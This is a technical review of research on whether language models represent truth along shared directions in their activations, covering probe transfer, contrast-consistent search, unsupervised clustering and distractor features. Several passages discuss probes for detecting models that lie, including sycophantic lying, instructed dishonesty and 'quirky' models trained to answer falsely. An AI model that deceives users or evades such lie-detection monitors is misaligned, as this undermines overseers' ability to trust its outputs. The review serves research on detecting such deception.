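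Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general direction becomes stronger than the polarity-dependent one after layer 12. The general direction also seems to extend beyond simple sentences. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on plain statements, using both directions, and tested it on scenarios in which the model itself lies. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The general direction is therefore useful to someone who has labelled affirmative and negated statements, but it isn't necessarily the most prominent division in the activations.

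### Different facts, different directions

The truth direction also seems to vary with the kind of fact, even without negation. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared a single direction, found from paired differences, with a probe that uses the whole vector.

| Statements | Pairs | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, full probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
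| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini interprets the first two rows as showing that truth is more concentrated along one direction when the model knows the facts. The differences of 0.051 and 0.062 are too similar to be strong evidence for this, especially with only 45 pairs of common facts. The last row is more persuasive. The full probe did almost as well on the mixture as on CounterFact alone, so the mixture wasn't much harder to classify, but the single direction lost most of its predictive value. This suggests that truth corresponds to different directions for CounterFact statements and TruthfulQA answers.

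Vicidomini then estimated a separate truth direction for each category of fact in 14 small models and compared the angles between these directions. The pattern of angles was similar across models. All 91 pairs of models showed some agreement, which averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement error. The pattern was absent at the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything. The variation between categories is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model or one dataset.

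### Groups by task

Azizian and colleagues studied more varied material, giving questions from seven datasets to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Three datasets contained general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), two contained arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K), one tested reading comprehension (SQuAD) and one covered biology (BioASQ). For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was correct, mainly from last-layer activations at the token that ends the answer.

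Probes trained on any one of the three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer to other datasets. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ.

A further test used sparse probes, which are trained to give most of the 3,584 coordinates a weight of exactly zero. They were about as accurate as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of datasets, the two probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30%.

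Azizian and colleagues also mapped the activations with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The answers grouped by dataset, with only the general-knowledge sets partly mixed. Correctness was a lesser distinction within those groups. Distances between groups on such a map mean little, but the map is direct evidence against the fourth claim, that truth is the most prominent division. Dividing these activations into two clusters would separate something like mathematics from everything else.

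The title's "orthogonal" is too strong for the numbers. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be substantial agreement. The sparse probes also exaggerate the separation. When several coordinates carry the same information, training keeps some and drops the others, and a slightly different dataset can change which ones it keeps.

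Azizian and colleagues' explanation for the failed transfer, that tasks form separate clusters, is also incomplete. Separate clusters wouldn't lower a probe's AUROC by themselves. If the same direction separated true from false in every cluster, moving to another cluster would add the same constant to every score, leaving their order and therefore the AUROC unchanged. In Dataset C, for example, topics formed distant clusters, but one boundary still separated true from false in all of them. For AUROC to fall, correctness has to lie along a different direction in the new task, or other variation in that task has to obscure it.

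Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about directions, using answers they supplied to the model. For each task, they used about 50 labelled questions to compute the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. The tasks were science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school biology (from the MMLU exam collection) and TruthfulQA. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between directions for different tasks never exceeded 0.31 and was mostly below 0.17.

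These cosines are noisy because 50 questions don't precisely determine a direction in thousands of dimensions. We can estimate from the signal-to-noise ratios that Armstrong and colleagues report that two separate measurements of the same direction in Qwen-2.5-1.5B would have a cosine of about 0.6. Noise therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between 1 and 0.17.

A better test is to use the science direction to choose answers in other tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

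| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The biology results suggest that a low cosine between two directions does not always mean separate representations. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction improved biology accuracy by 20 points, while the direction estimated from biology questions gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement to the small and uneven set of biology questions, which would also have lowered the cosine.

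The other failures may have less to do with truth. In HellaSwag, the right answer is the most natural continuation of a passage, which need not be true. TruthfulQA contains facts, but Armstrong and colleagues think its direction separates cautious answers from overconfident ones, which would mean it partly detects tone.

### Evidence for a shared direction

Ying and colleagues argue that some truth directions are general, some are specific to one kind of truth, and others are shared by several kinds. They wrote statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

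Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on five types of statement did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One kind was sycophantic lying. For the other, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user had asked for. A probe trained on the pretend liar's statements had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it often scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. It probably detected whether the model was doing what the user expected.

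But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one domain doesn't always find it. They also argue that Azizian and colleagues relied on a poor measure, the ordinary cosine. Across the seven datasets, its correlation with the success of transfer was only 0.59. In simulations by Ying and colleagues, it sometimes explained as little as 1% of the variation in transfer, while the version weighted by covariance always explained at least 95%.

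However, joint training can succeed even when the tasks share no common direction. Suppose each of k tasks has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Correct answers lie at 1 and incorrect ones at −1 along their task's direction, with the same noise in every direction. For each answer, a probe that adds up the k directions picks up signal from one direction and noise from all of them, so the separation between correct and incorrect answers falls from D standard deviations to D/√k. With seven tasks and D = 6, the joint probe still has a separation of 2.3 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.95.

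In this example, all the correct answers lie on the same side of one boundary, but they don't form a cluster. Ignoring any distance between the tasks themselves, which affects both comparisons equally, a correct answer in one task is √2 away from both the correct and the incorrect answers in another. Labels from one task would therefore not help classify answers in another.

If activations have a truth component of strength a that is shared across tasks, as well as task-specific components of strength b, then correct answers from different tasks are √2·b apart, while a correct and an incorrect answer from different tasks are √(4a² + 2b²) apart. Correct answers from different tasks are therefore closer to each other than to incorrect ones only because of the shared component.

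Azizian and colleagues' own results look rather like the first example. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and slightly worse than a probe trained on the target dataset alone. Leaving the target out of training lowered performance substantially. No weighted combination of the other six probes matched the target's own probe, even when the weights were chosen using labels from the target.

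Ying and colleagues found that probes for their five types of truth also work on a type left out of training, which is stronger evidence that the types share something. However, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated most of the statements, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced spurious features. If its false statements share a quirk of style, that would help probes transfer. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. A handful of tasks may be too few to isolate what they share.

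Ying and colleagues then tried to separate general directions from domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated the process. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions and those that several domains shared, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

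Interventions gave less clear results. Ying and colleagues shifted activations along each direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. Most of the domain-specific directions raised this relative probability slightly, but the general direction lowered it slightly. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, as in the example of seven unrelated tasks. However, the test used only factual questions, which would favour directions found from factual statements.

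### Several directions can still mean two clusters

More than one direction can influence a model's answers, even for simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to such statements. They then searched for up to five perpendicular directions. Adding any of these directions had to change the answer to a false statement to "Yes", and removing it had to change the answer to a true statement to "No". Replies to unrelated instructions had to stay much the same. All sums of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone.

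To test a cone, researchers drew 64 random directions from it and counted how often removing one from the model's activations made a truthful answer untruthful. In Qwen2.5-7B the rate was 100% for cones of one to five dimensions, and in Gemma-2-9B it was at least 97%. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B it fell from 100% for the two-dimensional cone to 27% for the five-dimensional one.

A cone of directions is compatible with a single cluster of true statements, because two compact groups can differ in five coordinates at once and a single line still joins their centres. The true statements split into several clusters when different kinds of statement involve different combinations of directions, as affirmative and negated ones do. The search for these directions also favoured ones that produce the words "Yes" and "No", so some may control the reply rather than represent whether the statement is true.

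### Statements read and answers written

The studies that disagree most about a shared direction used different texts and read them in different places.

| Study | Text | Where the researchers read the activations | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Mostly prepared statements | Average over tokens, layer 33 of the 70-billion-parameter model | High among five types of truth, poor for two kinds of lie |
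| Armstrong and colleagues | Supplied answers to questions | Last token, about two thirds of the way through the layers | Mostly good among exam subjects, weak or negative elsewhere |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | End of the answer, last layer | Good among general-knowledge datasets only |

Prepared false statements are made by changing a word, whereas a model's own answer is false because the model lacked the fact, misread the question or made a calculation error. A probe for the model's own mistakes may therefore detect the difficulty of the question or an uncertain style of answer. These signs could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic even if the model represented the truth of a finished statement in the same way for both. The choice of token and layer is a less likely explanation, because Azizian and colleagues got similar results one token earlier and at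 75% of the model's depth.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop a probe from relying on features such as length or style, which may differ between a model's correct and wrong answers. The researchers appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a probe to detect whether the appended word was right. It was right for half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the length or style of an answer could not by itself predict whether the word was right.

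The small neural networks were trained only on TriviaQA, with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two other question sets, their AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 (HaluEval) and 0.57 to 0.68 (PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things). Networks trained in the usual way, on correct and incorrect answers, did worse in five of the six comparisons, though they did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models. This fits the idea that superficial signs cause part of the apparent disagreement between tasks. But the usual networks also used a different token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

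Appending "False" works much like adding "not", so it creates the same four groups. A linear probe can use only the general component, while a neural network can also combine the appended word with the polarity-dependent component. This may be why the best linear probes reached only 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, while the neural networks reached 0.69 to 0.76.

The part of the signal that transferred was also not very prominent. In Gemma-2-2b-it, Bhandari and colleagues retrained the network on only the directions that captured most of the activations' size. With 64 directions, the network kept 95% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it was no better than guessing on PopQA. A search for clusters depends on the directions with the most variation, so it would probably miss this part of the signal.

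A few studies test whether truth directions found in statements a model reads also work on text it writes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements and applied them to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to TriviaQA questions. It reports effective transfer, although Poulis and colleagues describe it as weaker than the transfer to logical variations of the statements. When Armstrong and colleagues used their science direction to choose among five TriviaQA answers that the model had written, accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%. They suspect that the direction didn't help because the wording was longer and looser. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that format also matters in conversations, with good transfer between short ones that end with a lie but poor transfer to longer ones.

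The studies therefore measure overlapping things, and their results conflict less than their titles suggest. When a model reads plain statements, the true ones differ from the false ones along a direction shared across many subjects. The correctness of a model's own answers also has a common element, though a weaker one, at least for factual questions. The transferred AUROCs that Bhandari and colleagues report are all well below 0.92, the level at which two equal bell curves, added together, begin to show a dip between them.

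### Statements that are neither true nor false

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" has no truth value, because neither place exists. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote thousands of such statements using invented cities, medicines and words. They tested 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on these statements along with true and false ones. An invented city is absent from a model's training data, as some real cities are, so these statements stand in for facts that the data didn't cover.

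Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified statements like these as clearly true or clearly false. If truth were a scale from false to true, they should lie in the middle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had even let the probes leave a statement unclassified when it didn't clearly fit one class. A wide gap between true and false scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the facts behind the statements.

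Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a separate probe for each of three classes of statement (true, false and neither) to distinguish it from the other two. Their method also learns which tokens to use, because the full stop may not hold all the information. The true and false probes would have opposite directions if true and false were opposite ends of one line, but their directions spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 is the maximum.

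Adding a third class partly explains this. Put the centre of the true statements at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the neither statements at (0, h), with equal numbers of each. If each probe's direction is the average of its own class minus the average of everything else, the angle φ between the "true" and "false" directions satisfies

cos φ = (h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

The directions are exactly opposite when h is 0, at 120° when the three groups form an equilateral triangle, and perpendicular when h is 3. Only the third group moves between these cases, so truth and falsehood stay on the same line. The result is therefore good evidence that statements that are neither true nor false lie off the line between true and false, but weaker evidence that models represent truth and falsehood as separate properties.

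If the three groups in the same triangle are compact, k-means with two centres puts the two closest groups in one cluster. When h exceeds √3, or about 1.7, those are the true and false statements, so the method separates statements the model can evaluate from statements it can't. When h is smaller, the neither statements are grouped with either the true or the false ones. Looking for three clusters would separate all three groups in this example, but a researcher would need to know that there were three.

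The third group might reflect the odd spelling of invented words. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues therefore added statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and invented words with similar combinations of letters. In 21 models, they retrained a probe with one of these groups labelled "true" and counted how many real truths the new probe no longer classified as true.

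The two probes classified few statements differently. The median share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. We would expect such low rates if true statements form a distinct group, but they don't establish a gap between that group and others. Both probes had been trained to accept real truths, and in thousands of dimensions a probe can usually learn to accept another group while still accepting the first.

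*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that unfamiliar statements moved the boundary most and that fictional ones stayed more closely clustered. In the later version, the order was less consistent across subjects, and the differences were small. The effect was much larger when Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked the model to judge real ones. The model then rejected about half of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 27% after statements from fiction. These are changes in the model's answers, so they provide little evidence about how its activations were arranged beforehand.

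The true statements that crossed the boundary between clusters were often ambiguous, technical or obscure. Examples include the claims that a violin is a string and that Lima is in the United States, which is correct for Lima, Ohio. Such statements probably lie near the boundary, and the cluster assumption requires that few statements do. A list of well-known capitals contains hardly any of them, but a collection of questions that people can't answer might contain many.

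## What do methods without labels find when they look for clusters?

A method without labels picks up whatever varies most in the data, which in a mixed set of statements is often topic or polarity. Burns and colleagues cancelled much of this other variation by comparing each statement with its opposite. Their methods separated true from false statements well on some datasets, but later experiments showed that the same methods easily pick up features other than truth.

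### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in giving opposite answers to a question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher records the model's activation vector at the end of each text, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

The question's topic and wording are the same in both texts, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of their effect. In the earlier example with truth at ±1, topic at ±2 and noise of 0.2, a search for two groups split the statements by topic. If each statement is paired with its opposite, topic cancels out of the differences and truth becomes ±2. The variance is then 4.08 along the truth direction and 0.08 along every other direction, so the first principal component is the truth direction.

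The two texts also differ in their last word, which adds the same large shift to every difference. Burns and colleagues remove it by centring the two halves separately. They subtract the average "Yes" vector μ⁺ from the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector μ⁻ from the "No" vectors, which gives the pair difference

cᵢ = (xᵢ⁺ − μ⁺) − (xᵢ⁻ − μ⁻)

With one shared average, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts would still form two clusters, defined by the last word.

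Centring the "Yes" and "No" statements separately preserves the difference between true and false only because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others. If "Yes" were always right, subtracting the averages would remove that difference. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the variance along the truth direction falls to 36% of its value in a balanced set. If the centres of the true and false groups are then 10 units apart, the larger group's centre is only 1 unit from zero, so a threshold at zero may split that group. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets, and shows that imbalance can make the methods fail. When a question offers two options, a researcher can restore the balance by shuffling their order, but balancing a set of yes-or-no questions by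 selection requires knowing the answers.

### Two ways to look for groups

The simpler of the two clustering methods takes the first principal component of the pair differences and puts the threshold at zero. It relies on truth being the main thing that still varies among those differences.

The other method looks for a direction θ along which the differences form two compact groups. For the scores zᵢ = θ · cᵢ, it minimises

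L(θ) = [var(z | z < 0) + var(z | z ≥ 0)] / var(z)

The numerator of L adds the variances within the two groups, and the denominator is the variance of all the scores. Stretching the activations along a direction changes their variance but not L, so this method doesn't favour a direction just because the activations vary a lot along it.

Suppose the scores follow one bell curve with a variance of 1. Cutting it at zero gives two halves with a variance of 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, each, so L is 0.73. If the scores instead form two groups centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, L is 0.08/1.04, or 0.08. It approaches 0 as the groups get tighter. Other distributions fall in between:

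| Distribution of the scores | L |
|---|---|
| One bell curve | 0.73 |
| Two equal bell curves, 2 standard deviations apart | 0.64 |
| Evenly spread over a range | 0.50 |
| Two equal bell curves, 4 standard deviations apart | 0.37 |
| Two equal bell curves, 10 standard deviations apart | 0.08 |

An even spread has no gap, yet it scores better than two bell curves with a shallow dip between them. Among symmetrical distributions with a single peak at zero, the lowest possible score is 0.5, so only a score below that suggests a gap. Burns and colleagues reported the method's accuracy rather than its loss, so the depth of any gap is unknown.

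*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* mainly used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels on pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question. The probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² over the pairs, which pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1 and to be close to 0 or 1.

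None of these methods shows which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues suggest joining two statements from different groups with "or". The combined statement has to be true, so the group it falls into is the true one. In their experiments, though, they used the correct answers to choose whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including product reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-or-no questions. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The models are now very old, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

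| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Two-peak search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

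Calibrated prompting means asking the model a question, then moving the threshold so that it gives each answer half the time. Both clustering methods did slightly better than calibrated prompting on average, but more than 13 percentage points worse than the labelled probe.

If the scores on a single dataset formed two equal bell curves, an accuracy of 70% would mean that the curves' centers were only about one standard deviation apart, with no dip between them. But an average of 70% across datasets can include some where true and false statements separate almost perfectly and others where accuracy is at chance. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found such a range in Llama-2-7B, using activations both at the answer and at the full stop after it. The table gives the accuracy of single principal components of the pair differences on seven of their nine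 datasets.

| Dataset | Top component, at the answer | Top component, at the full stop | Best of the top five, at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Spanish vocabulary | 98% | 99% | 99% (first) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 92% (second) |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% (first) |
| COPA (plausible causes and effects) | 54% | 49% | 65% (fifth) |
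| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 49% | 58% | 66% (second) |

If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the 99% for cities implies that the density at the boundary is about an eighth of the density at either group's centre. The 87% for film reviews implies that the density hardly dips between the two centres.

On cities, the top component's accuracy fell from 99% at the answer to 51% at the full stop, one token later. The second component still contained the information about truth, but something else varied more. A researcher without labels could not have known to use the second component.

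### Clusters of pairs, not of statements

CCS was designed around the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, but this turned out to contribute little to its accuracy. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, calculated from slightly older figures than those above that the two clustering methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Most of the success therefore comes from the contrast pairs.

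One reason the methods perform so similarly is that the variance of the differences already rewards much of what CCS looks for. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores of the two texts along some direction, then

var(z⁺ − z⁻) = var(z⁺) + var(z⁻) − 2 cov(z⁺, z⁻)

The first two terms reflect confidence, because they are large when the scores are extreme. The last term reflects consistency, because it is large when the scores of the two texts in a pair move in opposite directions.

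The formula also helps explain the failure at the full stop. A direction can have large variance because both texts vary a lot along it, even if they vary independently. One of Schouten and Bloem's methods keeps only the covariance term, which is zero for such a direction. At the full stop, it scored 99% on cities and 93% on both number comparisons and Amazon reviews, where the top component had been close to chance.

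Pair differences can form perfect clusters even when there is no gap between true and false statements. Suppose the true text scores 10 and the false text 8 in one pair, while in another pair they score 3 and 1. The true text scores 2 more in both pairs, so the differences separate perfectly. But no threshold separates the true texts from the false ones, because the false text in the first pair scores higher than the true text in the second.

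*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that CCS's final decision depends only on the difference between the two texts in a contrast pair. In its plots of activations from a small T5 model on yes-or-no questions, the CCS boundary didn't cleanly separate true texts from false ones. Contrast pairs therefore support a narrower assumption, that *pairs* cluster by which of their two answers is true. This can still help with questions that have two known candidate answers, but not with classifying a statement on its own.

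A plot of a CCS probe's output can also show two peaks without there being two clusters, because converting the probe's scores into probabilities can itself create peaks. If scores are spread evenly from −20 to 20, about 89% of the probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9. Burns and colleagues illustrated CCS with a histogram of its probabilities on the COPA questions it was trained on. When Roger (2023) repeated the analysis on held-out questions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the histogram had a bump around 0.5, because the probe often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false.

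A probe can also give confident outputs while tracking something other than truth. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave far more confident outputs with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, than with those from its decoder, which produces the answer. But CCS was 52% accurate on the encoder and 98% accurate on the decoder.

These accuracies are less impressive when compared with those of random directions. Because researchers choose the better of the two assignments after seeing the answers, even an untrained probe tends to score above 50%. In Fry and colleagues' tests on five datasets, random directions averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS, 73% for the top principal component and 87% for a labelled probe. On GPT-Neo, CCS did slightly worse than random directions.

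Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, and in UnifiedQA the first direction scored 92% and the second 91%. Like the cones of directions that Yu and colleagues found, these results are compatible with two clusters. But they make it harder to treat any one direction as the model's representation of truth, because the directions may disagree on new questions.

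### When something else is more prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested CCS, the top principal component and k-means on texts containing another feature that splits them in two. They applied each method to the pair differences, with 50 random starting points. They used film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and topic classification. The models were T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters).

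In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half the contrast pairs and "Shed" to the other half, at random. All three methods had worked well on film reviews in Chinchilla without these words, but with them, accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The top component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and CCS did so from many starting points. In a plot of the top three components, the reviews were grouped mainly by the added word and less strongly by sentiment.

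The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of the words, even though both texts in a pair end with the same one. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose that this is because the model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activations by 10 units along some direction when "Banana" follows, and by 6 when "Shed" follows. Centring removes the average shift of 8, which leaves 2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair, so the pairs form a distinct cluster for each word. If truth contributes only ±1 along another direction, both PCA and k-means will separate the pairs by word rather than by truth.

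Farquhar and colleagues then tried a more realistic test. They introduced Alice in the text as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after the review they stated her opinion, chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Chinchilla's activations formed two main clusters, one for each opinion Alice could hold, and each cluster was subdivided by the review's sentiment.

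The direction may represent Alice's beliefs, or the methods may simply have detected whether her opinion and the proposed answer contained the same word, "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues say that their results fit both explanations. Neither explanation implies that the model had adopted Alice's view, and in both cases the clusters didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The distractors did not always mislead the methods. On topic classification in Chinchilla, the activations still divided mainly by the correct answer and only secondarily by "Banana" and "Shed", so the top component and k-means still did well. The instruction-tuned T5 was more resistant to the random words, although CCS sometimes found them. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the methods in Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several in the instruction-tuned T5. Farquhar and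 colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the difference. It may make the correct answer more prominent, but comparing two versions of one model can't establish that in general.

The results were also mixed when the text only implied Alice's view. It said that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers about companies instead of the correct ones. The top component and k-means mostly matched the correct answers, although the plot showed four clusters that could have been divided by either the correct answers or Alice's.

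Some distractors occur in the data without anyone adding them to mislead the method. Schouten and Bloem looked at COPA, in which a model picks the more likely of two causes or effects of an event. In Llama-2-7B, the leading direction tracked whether the chosen option was pleasant or unpleasant. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the options "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry" lay at opposite ends of this direction. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

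### Why the objective cannot single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS objective does not favour truth over other ways of dividing the questions. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and set h to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now let a probe output

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the consistency and confidence parts of the loss are both zero for every pair, even though the probe classifies questions by their number of letters. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be changed to classify the questions in any other way without affecting its loss.

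The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe on real activations can represent every such property, or that training would find it. For example, if the activations contain no information about the number of letters, a linear probe can't apply that rule to new questions. But the theorems do show that a low loss doesn't prove that a probe has found truth.

The clustering methods have the same weakness, because nothing in them refers to truth either. The two-peak search accepts any two compact groups. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, as with 600 pairs and the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA, every division of the pairs can have a direction that fits it exactly, just as a probe can fit random labels. L is then 0 for a random division as well as for the true one. Using several wordings of each question, as Burns and colleagues did, adds pairs and reduces the problem.

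More logical requirements might exclude features like "Banana" and "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such requirements would exclude features that represent other people's beliefs, because a person's opinions can also be consistent under negation, "and" and "or". Burns has argued that a model probably represents few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

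### Removing distractors by clustering first

Laurito and colleagues used the clusters in a method called cluster normalisation. They first average the two vectors in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out of the average, while the effect of a word such as "Banana" remains. They then cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need their number in advance. Finally, they centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" vectors separately within each cluster, before applying CCS or the top-component method.

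In the numerical example above, we now subtract the average shift of each group separately, which is 10 for the "Banana" pairs and 6 for the "Shed" pairs. This removes the effect of the words, so truth becomes the largest source of variation.

The table gives the accuracies for Mistral-7B. The first two tests use film reviews with an inserted distractor, and the third uses CommonClaim with nothing inserted.

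| Test | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Top component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| No distractor | Top component | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| No distractor | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |

With random words, the top component closed about 70% of the gap with the labelled probe. With Alice's opinion, it closed almost none of the gap, although CCS improved a great deal. Results changed in a similar direction in most of the five other models, but in Phi-2 the method made results worse in the test with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had, and her implied dislike of companies didn't mislead the methods at all. They suggest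 that smaller models such as Mistral-7B represent an implied opinion less clearly than Chinchilla does.

Cluster normalisation also did not reduce the effect of wording. When the CommonClaim prompt began by describing a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths, the top component's accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, with or without cluster normalisation. The labelled probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the wording changed how prominent the information was but not how easy it was to read with labels.

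The method depends on the pair averages containing the distractor and not the truth. Laurito and colleagues note that the averages do seem to exclude the truth in practice, but that this needs more study. If a model has already computed the answer before it processes "Yes" or "No", both vectors may contain that answer, and so will their average. The clusters could then separate questions by whether their answer is "Yes" or "No", and centring within them would remove the truth. The method may also fail to remove the sentiment in COPA, which switches between the two texts in a pair just as truth does and so may cancel out of the average. It could also fail to remove a distractor that varies gradually, without forming clusters.

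### Later tests

Truth is sometimes prominent enough for these methods to work even when a model gives false answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes trained with or without labels generalised well from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts with truthful answers to contexts with untruthful ones. This is encouraging if the probes can be trained on examples the model answers truthfully, but it doesn't help if another feature dominates those examples.

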